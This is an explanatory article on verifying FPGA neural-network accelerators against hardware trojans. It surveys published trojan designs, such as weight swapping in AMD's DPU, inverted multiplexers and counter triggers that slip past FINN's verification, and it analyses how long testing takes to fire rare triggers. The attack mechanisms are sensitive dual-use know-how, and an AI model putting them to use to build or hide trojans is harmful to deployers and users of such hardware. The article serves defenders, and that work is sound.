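# Verifying FPGA neural network accelerators against hardware trojans

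## What does a deployer receive, and where could a trojan have been added?

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose owner can change its circuit after manufacture by loading a configuration file, called a bitstream. The bitstream sets how the chip's parts connect and what each part computes, so the same chip can decode video with one bitstream and run a neural network with another. A circuit that runs a neural network in this way is a neural network accelerator. Engineers choose FPGAs for this when they need fast answers or low power use. *hls4ml* (Schulte, Ramhorst and colleagues, 2025) lists particle-physics experiments, network firewalls, self-driving cars, heart monitors and spacecraft among the uses of one tool for building accelerators.

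Few organisations build an FPGA neural network accelerator entirely by themselves. Most rely on a chip vendor's design software, ready-made circuit blocks from other firms (IP cores), or a finished bitstream from someone else. Any of these suppliers, or an intruder in their systems, could add logic that nobody ordered, known as a hardware trojan. The deployer, the organisation that will run the accelerator, wants to know whether its copy contains one. What it can find out depends mostly on which files it holds and whom it has reason to distrust.

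### Inside the chip

The basic element of an FPGA is the lookup table, or LUT, a tiny memory used in place of logic gates. According to *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025), a LUT with n inputs can reproduce any Boolean function of those inputs because it stores the function's truth table. A six-input LUT stores 64 bits, one for each combination of inputs, so flipping one bit changes the output for exactly one combination. Flip-flops beside the LUTs are registers that hold one bit from one clock tick to the next, which lets the circuit store information about earlier ticks. In AMD's 7-series chips, each logic block holds eight six-input LUTs and sixteen flip-flops (Forcha, Kajekusumadhar and colleagues, *Model Compression and Hardware-Aware Acceleration for Deep Learning on FPGAs*, 2026), and the chip repeats that block across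 its whole surface.

Two larger parts that matter for neural networks are block RAMs, which are on-chip memories that often hold the network's weights, and DSP blocks, which are hard-wired multiply-add units. Programmable wiring connects all of these, and the bitstream sets every LUT, memory, register and wire connection. The bitstream is nearly unreadable because vendors keep its format proprietary.

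### Trigger and payload

A trojan usually has a trigger, which is the condition that activates it, and a payload, which is what it then does. Triggers can be digital, such as a particular value or sequence of values inside the circuit, or analog, such as temperature or supply voltage (Waltoft-Olsen, Øverlier and Dyrkolbotn, 2025, *Trojan-Free FPGA Hardware?*). Possible payloads include leaking information, corrupting results and draining the battery (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025, *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*).

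A trojan that corrupted every answer would show up the first time anyone compared the accelerator's answers with the right ones. A trojan with a rare trigger is much harder to find by testing. Suppose it activates only when 64 particular bits of the input form one particular pattern. Random inputs match that pattern once in 2^64 tries on average, and an accelerator that handles a million images a second would need about 585,000 years to get through that many. With 32 bits, the same search takes a little over an hour. Each extra bit doubles the number of tests needed on average, yet the logic that recognises the whole 64-bit pattern fits in about 15 LUTs.

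Some triggers ignore the input and count inferences or clock ticks. Detecting them depends on how long the test runs without a reset, not on how varied the test images are.

### From trained network to bitstream

*FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026) uses an accelerator small enough to trace from input to output. Its network reads a 28 × 28 pixel image of a handwritten digit, passes it through three fully connected layers with 256, 256 and 10 outputs, and picks the digit with the highest score. It runs on a PYNQ-Z1, a development board with an AMD chip that combines an FPGA with an ordinary processor. Without a trojan, the accelerator classifies 92.96% of test images correctly, processes about 738,000 images a second, and uses about a quarter of the chip's LUTs and no DSP blocks.

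The flow begins with the **trained network**, a set of layers and weights in a framework such as PyTorch. The deployer may have trained or bought it. Somebody could have poisoned the network, but that is a software problem. No hardware check will find it, because an accelerator without a trojan would reproduce the poisoned behaviour.

The next item is the **quantised network**. FPGA arithmetic needs far fewer resources when each number has fewer bits, so a tool rounds the weights to short formats or retrains the network to work with them. In this example every weight is a single bit, which brings the 268,800 weights down to about 34 kilobytes. A malicious quantiser could alter weights during this step, but the quantised network still runs on an ordinary computer, so the deployer can measure its accuracy before any hardware exists.

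A compiler then turns the network into **HLS code**, which is C++ written for high-level synthesis, the automatic translation of C++ into a circuit description. The compiler here is FINN, an experimental framework from AMD's research arm. hls4ml, an open-source project with contributors from physics laboratories, universities and industry, does a similar job. It reads the network into an internal representation, optimises it, and fills in hand-written templates for each type of layer, with a separate set for each vendor's HLS compiler. Anyone who can alter a template or the generator can alter every accelerator it produces. Ahmed and colleagues modified FINN so that it added logic to the final layer without changing the trained weights. The generated C++ is readable, so a reviewer could look for such additions.

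A reviewer who does read it will find a lot of hardware that has no counterpart in the neural network. The build steps described in FINN's *Hardware Build and Deployment* add engines that move data in and out of memory, converters between data widths, and buffers between layers. Such logic is normal, so its presence alone is not grounds for suspicion.

An HLS compiler translates the C++ into **RTL** (register-transfer level code), the usual source language of circuits, written in Verilog or VHDL. FINN uses AMD's Vitis HLS for this step, except for a few layers that are ready-made RTL modules. In *Black-Hat High-Level Synthesis*, Pilato, Basu and colleagues (2018) argue that a compromised design tool can add a trojan at any step of the design cycle. They chose to study HLS because others had neglected it, and modified an open-source HLS compiler to add three example trojans to the circuits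 it produced. Between them, the trojans slowed a circuit down, wasted energy and weakened cryptographic cores.

AMD's Vivado software carries out the remaining steps. Synthesis turns the RTL into a **synthesised netlist**, a list of LUTs, flip-flops, memories and DSP blocks and the connections between them. A malicious synthesiser could add elements or change the contents of LUTs. Vivado then places each element on the chip and chooses wires to connect them, producing the **placed-and-routed netlist**. This step also makes harmless changes to the design, so a difference between the two netlists does not prove tampering. In *Assuring Netlist-to-Bitstream Equivalence using Physical Netlist Generation and Structural Comparison*, McKendrick, Faulkner and Goeders found Vivado merging two small LUTs into one physical LUT, swapping a LUT's input pins and reordering its truth table to match, and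 sending a signal through an otherwise idle LUT, probably because the route was easier. They also note that a user who exports a netlist from Vivado after placement and routing still gets the synthesised one, without these changes.

Finally, Vivado writes the **bitstream**. This is the worst place for a trojan to enter for the deployer, because every check on an earlier file still passes. *Malicious LUT* (2016) presents a trojan whose design remains formally equivalent to its source code, meaning that the two provably behave alike for every input, until the tool writes the bitstream. From then on, the payload is always active. The survey *Security of Cloud FPGAs* (2020) describes a demonstration of this kind of malicious flow on an open-source toolchain for Lattice's small iCE40 chips, which gave the attacker elevated privileges. A test of the configured chip might still catch an always-active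 payload, since it doesn't depend on a rare trigger.

An attacker can also alter the bitstream after the tools have generated it. *Trojan-Resilient NTT* (2026), a paper on protecting a cryptographic circuit, includes bitstream tampering at deployment in its threat model. McKendrick and colleagues cite researchers who worked out which parts of a bitstream controlled an encryption module and edited those parts so that an attacker could obtain the key.

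### What the deployer can compare against

Nearly every check compares the suspect circuit with something the deployer trusts. A golden design is a trusted version of the circuit itself, such as reviewed RTL or a netlist from a trusted tool. A golden model is a trusted software version of the neural network, whose outputs the hardware should reproduce. Hardware papers, including the one by Waltoft-Olsen and colleagues, often use "golden model" to mean the trusted circuit. A reader who misses this will think some checks need only trusted software when they need a trusted circuit.

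A deployer with a golden design can look directly for extra logic, even logic that has never switched on, whereas a deployer with just a golden model can only compare answers for the inputs it tries. The golden model should be the quantised network rather than the original. *Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2023) reports that quantising a traffic-sign network for an AMD accelerator reduced its accuracy from 97.43% to 94.49% with no trojan involved. A deployer who compared that hardware with the unquantised network would see many mismatches even without a trojan, and so would learn very little from them.

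### Four positions, two suspects

Deployers differ in what they hold, and four positions cover most cases.

In position A the deployer has the source and runs the tools, as when a team trains its own network and compiles it with FINN or hls4ml. FINN's *End-to-End Flow* notes that a user can stop the flow at any point and take out the intermediate result. In position B the deployer buys a core as readable source, such as RTL or HLS code that a contractor generated, and builds the bitstream itself.

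Position C is the buyer of an encrypted core or a netlist. AMD supplies its own accelerator, the Deep Learning Processing Unit (DPU), in encrypted form. For the version that runs on Alveo data-centre cards, AMD's *IP Facts* (2021) lists the design files as "Encrypted RTL" and both the test bench and simulation model as "Not Provided". AMD also publishes encrypted Verilog of a DPU for smaller chips. Warnecke and colleagues point out that researchers have broken the encryption standard used, IEEE 1735, so an attacker could recover, change and re-encrypt a core that an honest buyer cannot read. Other suppliers ship netlists. Rambus' *Hardent VESA DSC v1 2b encoder IP AMDXilinx FPGAs* (2023), for a video-compression core, lists the encoder as a netlist, with only its register and interface modules as RTL.

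In position D the deployer receives only a bitstream. Sundance, which sells FPGA boards, describes a DPU build whose final output is a bitstream, a container file and two small description files. A deployer who receives only those files has the circuit in its least readable form.

The deployer must also decide whom it suspects. If it trusts the source but suspects the design tool, it can use the source as a golden design and check whether the tool added anything. If it suspects the core's supplier, the source itself may contain the trojan. An uncompromised tool would then compile the trojan into the bitstream, and a proof that the bitstream matches the source would still succeed.

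| Position | What the deployer holds | Trusted reference if the tool is the suspect | Trusted reference if the supplier is the suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Source, and it runs the tools | Its own reviewed source | Golden model; few bought blocks to doubt |
| B | A bought core as readable source | The bought source | Golden model, and source it can inspect |
| C | An encrypted core or a netlist | A delivered netlist, for placement onwards; no readable reference for an encrypted core | Golden model |
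| D | A bitstream | Golden model | Golden model |

The last column assumes that the deployer has the network. A buyer in position D who receives an accelerator with built-in weights but no copy of the quantised network has no golden model, and can only judge whether the answers look right. According to AMD's *DPU IP Details and System Integration*, the same DPU bitstream can run different networks, whereas FINN builds a circuit for one network only. The buyer of a DPU can therefore load its own network and compare results. The supplier of a trojaned DPU would normally not know in advance which network to attack.

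Position A offers less assurance than it seems to. A FINN or hls4ml user typically writes no HLS code, because the user supplies only the network and the layer templates come from the project. The compiler is therefore both design tool and block supplier, and the user has a golden design only after someone they trust has reviewed the generated code. When a buyer builds AMD's DPU with AMD's Vivado, the block supplier and the tool vendor are also the same company. This is not an accusation against AMD, but the buyer cannot use one to check the other.

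Warnecke and colleagues argue that when the supplier is malicious, no trojan-free circuit exists for comparison, the supplier would be the one doing the formal verification, and reverse engineering is the only viable option. This seems right, or nearly right, for positions C and D. It is too strong for position B, where the buyer has readable source and can run its own analysis, though the buyer still has to know what to look for.

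### Trojans outside the laboratory

Public evidence of hardware trojans in the wild is limited, according to McKendrick and colleagues. Waltoft-Olsen and colleagues say that the small number of published attacks makes the threat hard to grasp. *ATTRITION* (2022) argues that the danger is practical and gives three examples in silicon. Researchers made two of them, one that weakened a random number generator used in Intel processors and one that gave an attacker higher privileges on a purpose-built chip. The third is a backdoor that researchers found in a military-grade chip.

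*Hardware Trojan Detection using Graph Neural Networks* (2022) apparently describes that last example, dating it to 2012 and placing it in the ProASIC3, an FPGA family from Actel, later Microsemi. The undocumented function let someone extract secret keys and control the chip's configuration. It was in the chip itself, not in a design loaded onto it. Its existence does not establish whether anyone meant harm, since a forgotten access route for factory testing could look much the same. None of these works reports a trojan in a neural network accelerator that a customer had bought and used.

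The lack of reported cases may mean that such trojans are very rare, or that hardly anyone looks for them and the available tools would rarely find them. Waltoft-Olsen and colleagues cite a survey by Xue and others which concluded that real-world insertion is achievable but demands great skill and resources, and they note that this makes the cost of defence hard to justify. The survey covered the supply chain for manufactured chips, where an attacker needs access to a design house or a factory. Inserting a trojan into an FPGA design looks easier. Ahmed and colleagues compiled their trojaned accelerators on a single PC with 32 GB of memory, and they assumed an attacker who could modify the FINN compiler.

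## What would such a trojan do, and what traces would it leave?

Nobody has reported a trojaned accelerator from the field, so a check can only be tested against the more than a dozen designs that researchers have built in laboratories. The researchers wanted to show that the attack works and is hard to notice, so they tend to report large accuracy losses and small circuits. A real attacker might accept a more noticeable circuit or want a subtler effect.

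Published trojan designs are spread across the accelerator. *Hardware Trojan Attacks on the Reconfigurable Interconnections* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists earlier trojans in the multiply-add units, the activation functions, the memory path, the buffer for bias values and the final prediction. A deployer who inspected only the arithmetic would miss most of them.

### Swapped weights in a commercial core

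Warnecke and colleagues put their trojan into a commercial product, AMD's DPU. They ran it on a ZCU104, a development board whose AMD Zynq UltraScale+ chip combines ARM processors with an FPGA. AMD publishes the DPU for this chip family on GitHub as encrypted Verilog.

The trojan exploits the way the DPU loads its weights. In the configuration that the researchers chose, the core has room for about half a megabyte of weights, but the network they ran needs more than 14 megabytes, so the weights are loaded in pieces. The processor sends an instruction containing a memory address, and the core's load unit copies data from that address into on-chip memory. The trojan adds a short list of addresses and a small store of replacement weights to this unit. When an instruction contains a listed address, the trojan replaces a few 16-byte lines with its own values and passes the rest through. The core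 then does its arithmetic correctly, but with the wrong weights. The network's file and its copy in external memory never change, so verifying the file's checksum does not reveal the trojan.

Because the supplier usually doesn't know the customer's network, Warnecke and colleagues split the attack in two. The supplier ships the core with no weight changes stored in the trojan. Later, somebody with access to the device, such as a mechanic in a car workshop, copies the network, works out which weights to change and loads the changes into the trojan. Until then the core gives the right answer for every input and every network, so it would pass even a perfect acceptance test. In their experiment, the researchers loaded the changes through a new bitstream instead of building a hidden loading route. An attacker who needed such a route would have to add logic that the reported figures don't include.

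The network was VGG-16, a standard image-recognition design, trained to read German traffic signs. The trigger is a visible pattern that covers 50 × 50 pixels of a 200 × 200 image, or 6.25% of it. When the pattern appears on a stop sign, the altered network classifies it as "right of way". The researchers used no training data for the attack, only 30 photographs of stop signs that they took themselves. Before quantisation, changing seven weights gave a 90% success rate. Rounding the weights to 8 bits weakened the effect, and on the DPU 30 changed weights gave 78.15%. Beyond 40 changes the rate levelled off at 83%. Accuracy on ordinary signs stayed at about 94%, the same as for the quantised network on a clean DPU.

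The paper gives the 30 weights as 0.069% of the parameters. That figure matches the last layer alone, which has about 44,000 weights. A whole VGG-16 has more than 14 million, so their share of the whole network is probably below 0.001%.

The trojan leaves few traces visible from the outside. It adds no clock cycles, so the accelerator runs as fast as before. It enlarges the circuit by 0.24%, which is about 300 elements if the percentage counts LUTs and flip-flops alike (the clean core uses 37,379 LUTs and 90,309 flip-flops). A buyer has no clean core to compare the size with.

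Updating the network may not disable the backdoor either. In a software experiment on three other networks, Warnecke and colleagues retrained each one for 20 rounds on new images. In most cases, the backdoors still worked about 90% of the time.

### Wrong connections between the arithmetic units

Hou and colleagues attacked the connections between multiply-add units rather than the weights. Their accelerator, RNA, runs on an AMD Zynq XC7Z100 chip and handles image filters of three sizes. To change size, it regroups its multiply-add units through multiplexers, which are switches that pass on one of several inputs. The trojan inverts the control signal of one multiplexer. With 3 × 3 filters, for instance, the sum from one group of units is wrongly added to the next group's sum, which corrupts the second group's results.

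The researchers tried two triggers. One is the configuration word that selects the filter size, so the payload acts whenever the accelerator uses that size. Accuracy fell from 98.21% to 8.93% for LeNet, a small digit-reading network, and to 10% for two larger networks, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. The paper's results table shows that 8.93% and 86.20% are the accuracies left after triggering, although the abstract presents them as the range of accuracy losses. A single test run with an affected network would reveal a trojan with this trigger.

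The other trigger is a pattern of bits in the image data, which gives a measure of how rare a trigger becomes as it gets longer. Hou and colleagues used 50,000 images from two standard collections, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and MNIST (handwritten digits).

| Length of trigger | CIFAR-10 images that activate it | MNIST images that activate it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 99.98% | 86.23% |
| 12 bits | 94.99% | 30.49% |
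| 16 bits | 37.53% | 4.15% |
| 20 bits | 5.42% | 0.45% |
| 24 bits | almost none | almost none |

These rates are much higher than they would be if the trigger checked only one fixed position, where eight random bits match about once in 256 tries. The trigger circuit presumably compares the pattern with all the data that streams past, which gives it thousands of chances to match per image. Random testing is therefore more likely to find such a trigger than the pattern's length suggests, although 50,000 images still failed to expose a 24-bit one.

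With the 20-bit trigger, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, depending on the network. Ordinary images can't account for this, because only 0.45% of the ordinary digit images activated the trojan, yet the digit network lost 12 points. The researchers must have altered some of the test images to carry the pattern, and they show that such alterations are almost invisible to a person.

The trojan added 228 LUTs to an accelerator that uses 84,350, an increase of 0.27%. Hou and colleagues place it away from the critical path, the slowest route through the circuit, which limits the clock speed. It should therefore cause no slowdown, though they report no timing measurements.

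They also propose a detector, a delay circuit whose responses depend on the multiplexers' control signals. It takes 484 LUTs, about twice as many as the trojan, and it needs recorded responses from a clean accelerator. When they tried it on an active trojan, 91% to 98% of the responses still matched the clean ones in the settings that should have exposed it, which leaves a narrow margin if measurement noise also flips a few responses.

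### Newer designs from 2025 and 2026

*Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (Raptis, Kling and colleagues, 2025) describes a trojan for networks whose neurons exchange brief pulses and are silent most of the time. The trojan monitors one neuron. When a specially computed input makes that neuron emit a particular series of pulses, the trojan forces it to fire at every time step from then on. On a ZCU104 board, an accelerator that recognises the suits of playing cards dropped from 85% accuracy to 25%, because it answered "hearts" every time. Since one triggering input spoils all later answers, a deployer who repeated the acceptance test afterwards would notice immediately.

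This trojan added 62 LUTs to the original 44,704 and raised power consumption from 3.516 to 3.517 watts. The number of flip-flops fell by eight, which Raptis and colleagues attribute to the synthesis tool's optimisations. A trojaned design can therefore use fewer of some elements than the clean one, so a small difference in element count is weak evidence either way.

A trojan can lower a network's accuracy gradually. In *Tiny Changes, Big Drops*, Grimsholm, Westergren and colleagues built six trojans that do this by tampering with the network's weights. On a Zybo Z7-20 board, the accuracy of a LeNet-5 accelerator eventually fell as low as 15.2%. The trojans needed at most 136 LUTs and less than 0.025 watts. An operator who noticed the slow decline would probably suspect a dirty lens or a change in the incoming images before suspecting the chip.

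*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) divides the trojan between the network and the chip. The attacker alters one to three neurons so that they take unusually high values when an image contains a particular 3 × 3 pixel square. A small added circuit raises the score of the attacker's chosen class when these values exceed a threshold. In software, the altered network classifies images with the square correctly, so scans for backdoors find nothing. With the added circuit, the network assigned between 93% and 100% of such images to the chosen class.

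The circuit took up at most 0.1% more area, but that figure comes from synthesis for a custom 45-nanometre chip and a network with 32-bit floating-point numbers, so it does not carry over to an FPGA accelerator with 1-bit or 8-bit numbers. The attack also depends on altered weights. A deployer who trained the network could look for the alteration by comparing the device's weights with its own, if it can still read them. Amgain and colleagues consider this practically impossible once the weights are inside the finished device. It is easier with a DPU, which loads its weights from external memory.

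Ahmed and colleagues also cite attacks on other targets. A 2026 attack targets accelerators for transformers, the type of network behind language models, and a 2025 attack on Gemmini, an accelerator generator, uses hidden instructions to change weights.

| Trojan | Place | Trigger | Effect on outputs | Added circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnecke and colleagues | Weight-loading unit of the DPU | Target network running, and a pattern in the image | 78.15% of stop signs with the pattern become "right of way" | 0.24% |
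| Hou and colleagues | Connections between multiply-add units | Filter size, or bits in the image data | Accuracy falls to about 10%, or by 11 to 14 points | 228 LUTs (0.27%) |
| Raptis and colleagues | One neuron | Rare series of pulses | Accuracy falls from 85% to 25% and stays there | 62 LUTs (0.14%) |
| Grimsholm and colleagues | Network weights | Builds up over time | Accuracy falls gradually, to 15.2% at worst | Up to 136 LUTs (0.30%) |
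| Amgain and colleagues | One to three neurons and the output scores | Small square in the image | 93% to 100% of images with the square get the chosen class | Up to 0.1%, on a custom chip |

The size of a trojan depends mainly on its trigger and payload, and much less on the accelerator around it. Raptis and colleagues point out that their trojan would stay the same size in a larger network. A check that flags growth above a set percentage would therefore work worst on the largest accelerators.

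### Leaks that leave the answers correct

The trojans described so far all eventually cause a wrong answer, but a trojan that steals information doesn't have to. Hou and colleagues mention an older design called MOLES, which leaks a secret by generating side-channel signals, physical traces such as variations in power use.

Researchers have since made neural networks leak their answers through power use without adding any circuit to the accelerator. They trained the networks both to classify correctly and to draw power in a distinct pattern for each class, then compiled them with FINN and ran them on two ZCU104 boards. They placed sensors built from ordinary FPGA logic and wiring elsewhere on each chip, with no direct connection to the accelerator. The sensors shared a power supply with the accelerator, so they could detect the small voltage changes it caused. The researchers averaged ten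 measurements of each input and trained a classifier to infer the accelerator's answer from the average.

For a digit-reading network with 256 neurons in each hidden layer, the classifier recovered the answer 89% of the time, compared with 56% for a normally trained network. For a larger network on CIFAR-10, the figures were 75% and 42%. The special training lowered accuracy by about two percentage points for most networks and about four for the worst affected. Ordinary retraining for another 100 rounds barely reduced the leak.

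The 56% success rate without the trojan is well above the roughly 10% expected from guessing among ten digits, so even an untampered accelerator leaks a lot of information to anyone who can measure its power supply. Because the trojan enlarges an existing leak, it is hard to say how much leakage should count as evidence of tampering.

Like any poisoned network, this one passes every check of the accelerator itself, because only the weights have changed. The sensors are easier to find, at least in principle, because they are circuits, and a chip that only one customer uses has no obvious need for them. But if several customers share a chip in the cloud, the sensors may be in another customer's design, which the deployer cannot inspect.

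Trojans can also leak data through ordinary connections. In one experiment, a trojan in an FPGA accelerator tracked memory traffic and sent the information out through a serial port, which revealed the network's architecture. An accelerator can also attack other circuits on the same chip while its own outputs stay correct. Researchers built one whose activity causes timing errors in an encryption circuit, and an attacker can use such errors to recover the key.

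### Four test cases

Four cases cover most of this range and put different demands on a check.

1. **A counter in generated code.** The deployer trains its own network and compiles it with FINN, so it is in position A. A compromised compiler adds a counter to the final layer, as in the trojan by Ahmed and colleagues, and the circuit changes the class scores once the counter reaches a set value. The content of the images makes no difference. The extra logic appears in the generated C++ and in every file that the tools produce from it.

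2. **A model-specific trigger in a purchased core.** The deployer buys an encrypted core, as in position C, and runs its own network on it. The core replaces a few weights only when that network runs, and the answers change only for images with a particular pattern. Before somebody programs the trojan, the answers do not change at all. The trace is a few hundred elements in a circuit that the deployer cannot read.

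3. **A change that appears only in the bitstream.** The source code, the RTL and both netlists are clean. The design tool may make the change in its last step, as with the malicious LUT, or somebody may edit the finished file. Ender, Swierczynski and colleagues (2019), in *Insights into the Mind of a Trojan Designer*, study the second route and note that an attacker can use it after the product has shipped. The deployer can find the trace only in the bitstream or in the behaviour of the configured chip.

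4. **A leak that never alters an output.** A hidden circuit beside the accelerator measures supply voltage or records memory traffic and makes the readings available to an attacker. Every answer agrees with the golden model, however long the test runs. The circuit itself is the main trace, since it does nothing that the neural network needs. If the same supplier also trained the network, the weights may strengthen the leak, and they add no logic for a hardware check to find.

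## Would testing against a software model catch a rarely triggered trojan?

A deployer who has the quantised network can run the same inputs through the software and the accelerator and compare the outputs. This doesn't require source code, a netlist or the supplier's help, so a buyer in position D can do it as well as a team that compiled its own accelerator. It finds a trojan only if the trigger fires during the test and the payload changes a value that the deployer compares. Trojans with short triggers or small counters often meet both conditions. A 64-bit trigger will almost certainly not fire, even in a long test.

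### From the software model to the board

A deployer who also holds the intermediate files can repeat the comparison at each stage of the build:

1. The deployer runs a set of test images through the quantised model in Python and stores the outputs as the reference for everything that follows.
2. In C simulation, an ordinary compiler turns the generated C++ into a program for a PC, and the deployer feeds it the same images.
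3. In RTL co-simulation, a simulator steps through the generated Verilog one clock tick at a time. AMD's *RTL Code* describes a tool that automates this by recording test inputs from the original model, running them through the generated code and checking that the results match.
4. The deployer loads the bitstream into the chip and runs the images on the board.

The stage where outputs first differ shows roughly where the change was introduced. Logic that a compromised compiler adds to the C++ can show up from C simulation onwards. A malicious LUT shows up only on the board, because the tool activates it while writing the bitstream.

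Simulation gets slower as it models the hardware more closely. In *Verification of Inferencing Algorithm Accelerators*, Klein and Solanti (2023) describe verifying a network that recognises spoken words at Siemens. The C++ source for the hardware took 1.2 hours to run 80 test cases, or 54 seconds each. RTL simulation took 34.4 hours for eight cases, nearly 300 times slower per case. For Tiny YOLO, an object-recognition network, they put a single inference in RTL simulation at 28 hours. Long tests therefore have to run on the board.

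Comparing the hardware with a software model is most useful when their outputs must match bit for bit, but even a trojan-free design doesn't always match exactly. *Real-time graph neural networks on FPGAs for the Belle II electromagnetic calorimeter* (Haide, Neu and colleagues, 2026) describes an accelerator built for a particle-physics experiment. Over 18,325 recorded data windows, its C simulation matched the hardware bit for bit, but the Python model at first agreed poorly. The causes included the hardware's merging of input scaling into the first layer, truncated intermediate results and a different rounding rule. After the team fixed these, a few differences remained because the sorting routine could order items differently in each version. The team left these differences in because they hardly affected the physics.

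Designs built with hls4ml also vary in how closely they match the software model. *Fast Jet Tagging with MLP-Mixers on FPGAs* (2025) reports bit-accuracy between the quantised Python model and the generated firmware. *Spiking Neural Network inference on FPGAs with hls4ml* (2026) reports about 98% agreement between the PyTorch model and the generated C++. At 98% agreement, a test with 10,000 images would produce around 200 mismatches without any trojan, and ten more caused by a trojan would not stand out. A deployer who wants to use this check has to choose a design flow that can match the software exactly, and has to resolve any mismatches with ordinary causes before the test is of much use.

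The reference must come from a step before the one the deployer suspects. If the deployer suspects the compiler, the C simulation can't be the reference, because a trojan in the generated C++ would be in both the simulation and the hardware, and their outputs would agree. The C simulation matches the board closely, and Haide and colleagues reasonably used it as the reference for studying physics performance.

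### Why an accuracy score is a weaker test

An accuracy score shows how many images an accelerator got wrong, but not which ones. Two accelerators can both score 92.96% and still disagree on hundreds of images. A trojan that changes the label of an image the network already misclassifies doesn't lower the score.

The larger problem is that a deployer who compares the accelerator with the original network has to tolerate some accuracy loss from quantisation, and an attacker can keep the trojan's effect within that tolerance. A bit-exact comparison with the quantised model needs no tolerance, so one unexplained mismatch is enough to start an investigation.

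Detection also depends on which outputs the deployer compares. *BitLogic* (2026), a framework for networks built directly from LUTs, checks each design on its full test set by simulating the generated hardware code, and reports perfect agreement. It calls the result bit-exact, but the comparison covers only the one-byte class number. A payload that shifts the class scores without changing the predicted class would pass this check.

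How far an internal error spreads depends on the network. Klein and Solanti warn that neural networks tolerate individual failed operations, so one correct inference doesn't prove that the implementation is correct. Haide and colleagues found that their deep network was much more sensitive, and that changing a single bit in a 16-bit input sometimes altered the final predictions substantially. In simulation, comparing class scores with the software model's, or better, comparing the output of every layer, removes most of this uncertainty. These comparisons are harder on the board because many accelerators output only the winning class. The deployer can build a version that outputs the scores, but then it has tested a different bitstream from the one it will use.

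### FINN-Tro

The counter trojan by Ahmed and colleagues shows how a compromised accelerator can pass a tool's own comparison. They altered two parts of the FINN compiler, the step that picks a hardware implementation for each layer and the step that writes the C++. Normally the last layer sends its ten class scores straight to a block that picks the highest. The trojaned version first stores the scores in a buffer, where the added circuit can change them.

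The periodic trigger fires on every fifth image, and the persistent trigger fires on the fifth image and stays on. The researchers combined each trigger with three payloads and tested all six configurations on the small digit-reading network from the first section and on a larger network for CIFAR-10.

| Payload | Trigger | Accuracy on MNIST digits | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accelerator) | None | 92.96% | 84.19% |
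| Raise the score of class 3 | Periodic | 76.20% | 69.80% |
| Raise the score of class 3 | Persistent | 10.12% | 10.00% |
| Swap the scores of two classes | Periodic | 89.67% | 81.38% |
| Swap the scores of two classes | Persistent | 74.74% | 68.97% |
| Lower the score of class 3 | Periodic | 91.43% | 83.29% |
| Lower the score of class 3 | Persistent | 84.33% | 78.84% |

The accuracy losses range from 0.90 to 82.84 percentage points, and simple arithmetic predicts them fairly well. For example, if every fifth answer is "3" and about a tenth of the digits are threes, accuracy should be about 0.8 × 92.96 + 0.2 × 10, or 76.4%. The measured accuracy was 76.20%.

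The trojan is large by the standards of the designs in the previous section. On the digit network it added up to 922 LUTs to the original 13,743 (6.71%) and up to 1,498 flip-flops to the original 20,012 (7.49%). On the CIFAR-10 network the largest increases were 2.50% and 3.98%, respectively. Measuring power doesn't help detect the trojan, because ten of the twelve trojaned accelerators used slightly less power than the clean ones, and the largest difference in either direction was 11 milliwatts. Throughput fell by at most 3.5%. A buyer would see nothing odd in these figures without a clean version for comparison, such as the same network built with an untampered copy of FINN, which would make 900 extra LUTs immediately noticeable.

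FINN's own check missed all six configurations. FINN's *Functional Verification* describes running a network during the build in Python, as compiled C++ for individual layers, or as a simulation of the generated Verilog. FINN's *Builder* lists five points in the build where a user can turn on such a run, three in Python, one in C++ and one in Verilog, all off by default. Each compares the result for a stored input with a stored expected output, and none runs after the bitstream step.

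According to Ahmed and colleagues, the check supports only one input per run and resets the design's state each time. The counter therefore starts at zero, counts one image and never reaches five. Repeating the check would not help, because each run resets the counter.

Running five images in a row without a reset would have fired the trigger. A deployer comparing class scores would almost always detect the trojan on the fifth image. Comparing only labels would take longer to expose the weakest configuration, which lowers the score of class 3 and so changes the label only when the network would otherwise have output "3". On ordinary digits, a mismatch would appear about once in 50 to 65 images, which the board processes in a fraction of a second.

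So the experiment exposes a gap in FINN's verification, but it is weaker evidence about deployers who test their own hardware. Ahmed and colleagues fixed the trigger count at five images so that others could reproduce the work, and they note that an attacker could choose a larger one. Whether testing catches the trojan depends on that count. Even five images can be too many for RTL simulation, since a design like Tiny YOLO takes 28 hours per image and would need almost six days to reach the trigger.

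### How long a test has to run

If a trigger needs k particular bits to have particular values, and each test sets those bits at random, the chance that one test fires the trigger is 1 in 2^k. The chance that n tests all miss it is (1 − 2^−k)^n, which is very close to e^(−n/2^k). Setting this to 5% gives n = 2^k × ln 20, so a deployer needs about 3 × 2^k tests for a 95% chance of firing the trigger.

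The two clean accelerators in the FINN-Tro experiment process 737,655 and 1,995 images a second, so the tests would take this long:

| Trigger length | Tests for a 95% chance | Digit network | CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 197,000 | 0.3 seconds | 1.6 minutes |
| 24 bits | 50 million | 68 seconds | 7 hours |
| 32 bits | 12.9 billion | 4.9 hours | 75 days |
| 40 bits | 3.3 trillion | 52 days | 52 years |
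| 48 bits | 844 trillion | 36 years | 13,400 years |
| 64 bits | 5.5 × 10^19 | 2.4 million years | 880 million years |

The practical limit is a trigger somewhere between 32 and 40 bits wide for a fast accelerator and around 30 bits for a slow one. Testing on a thousand boards would raise the limit by only ten bits. The software model would also have to compute a reference answer for every input, which means 12.9 billion inferences for the 32-bit test.

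Counter triggers don't depend on chance. A 32-bit counter that adds one per inference is certain to pass through every value it can hold within 2^32 images, which takes 1.6 hours on the digit network and 25 days on the CIFAR-10 network. A 48-bit counter would take 12 years on the first and about 4,500 years on the second. Extra boards don't shorten the test, because each has its own counter that starts from zero. The reference takes little computation, because the deployer can loop the same few thousand images and compare the answers with stored ones.

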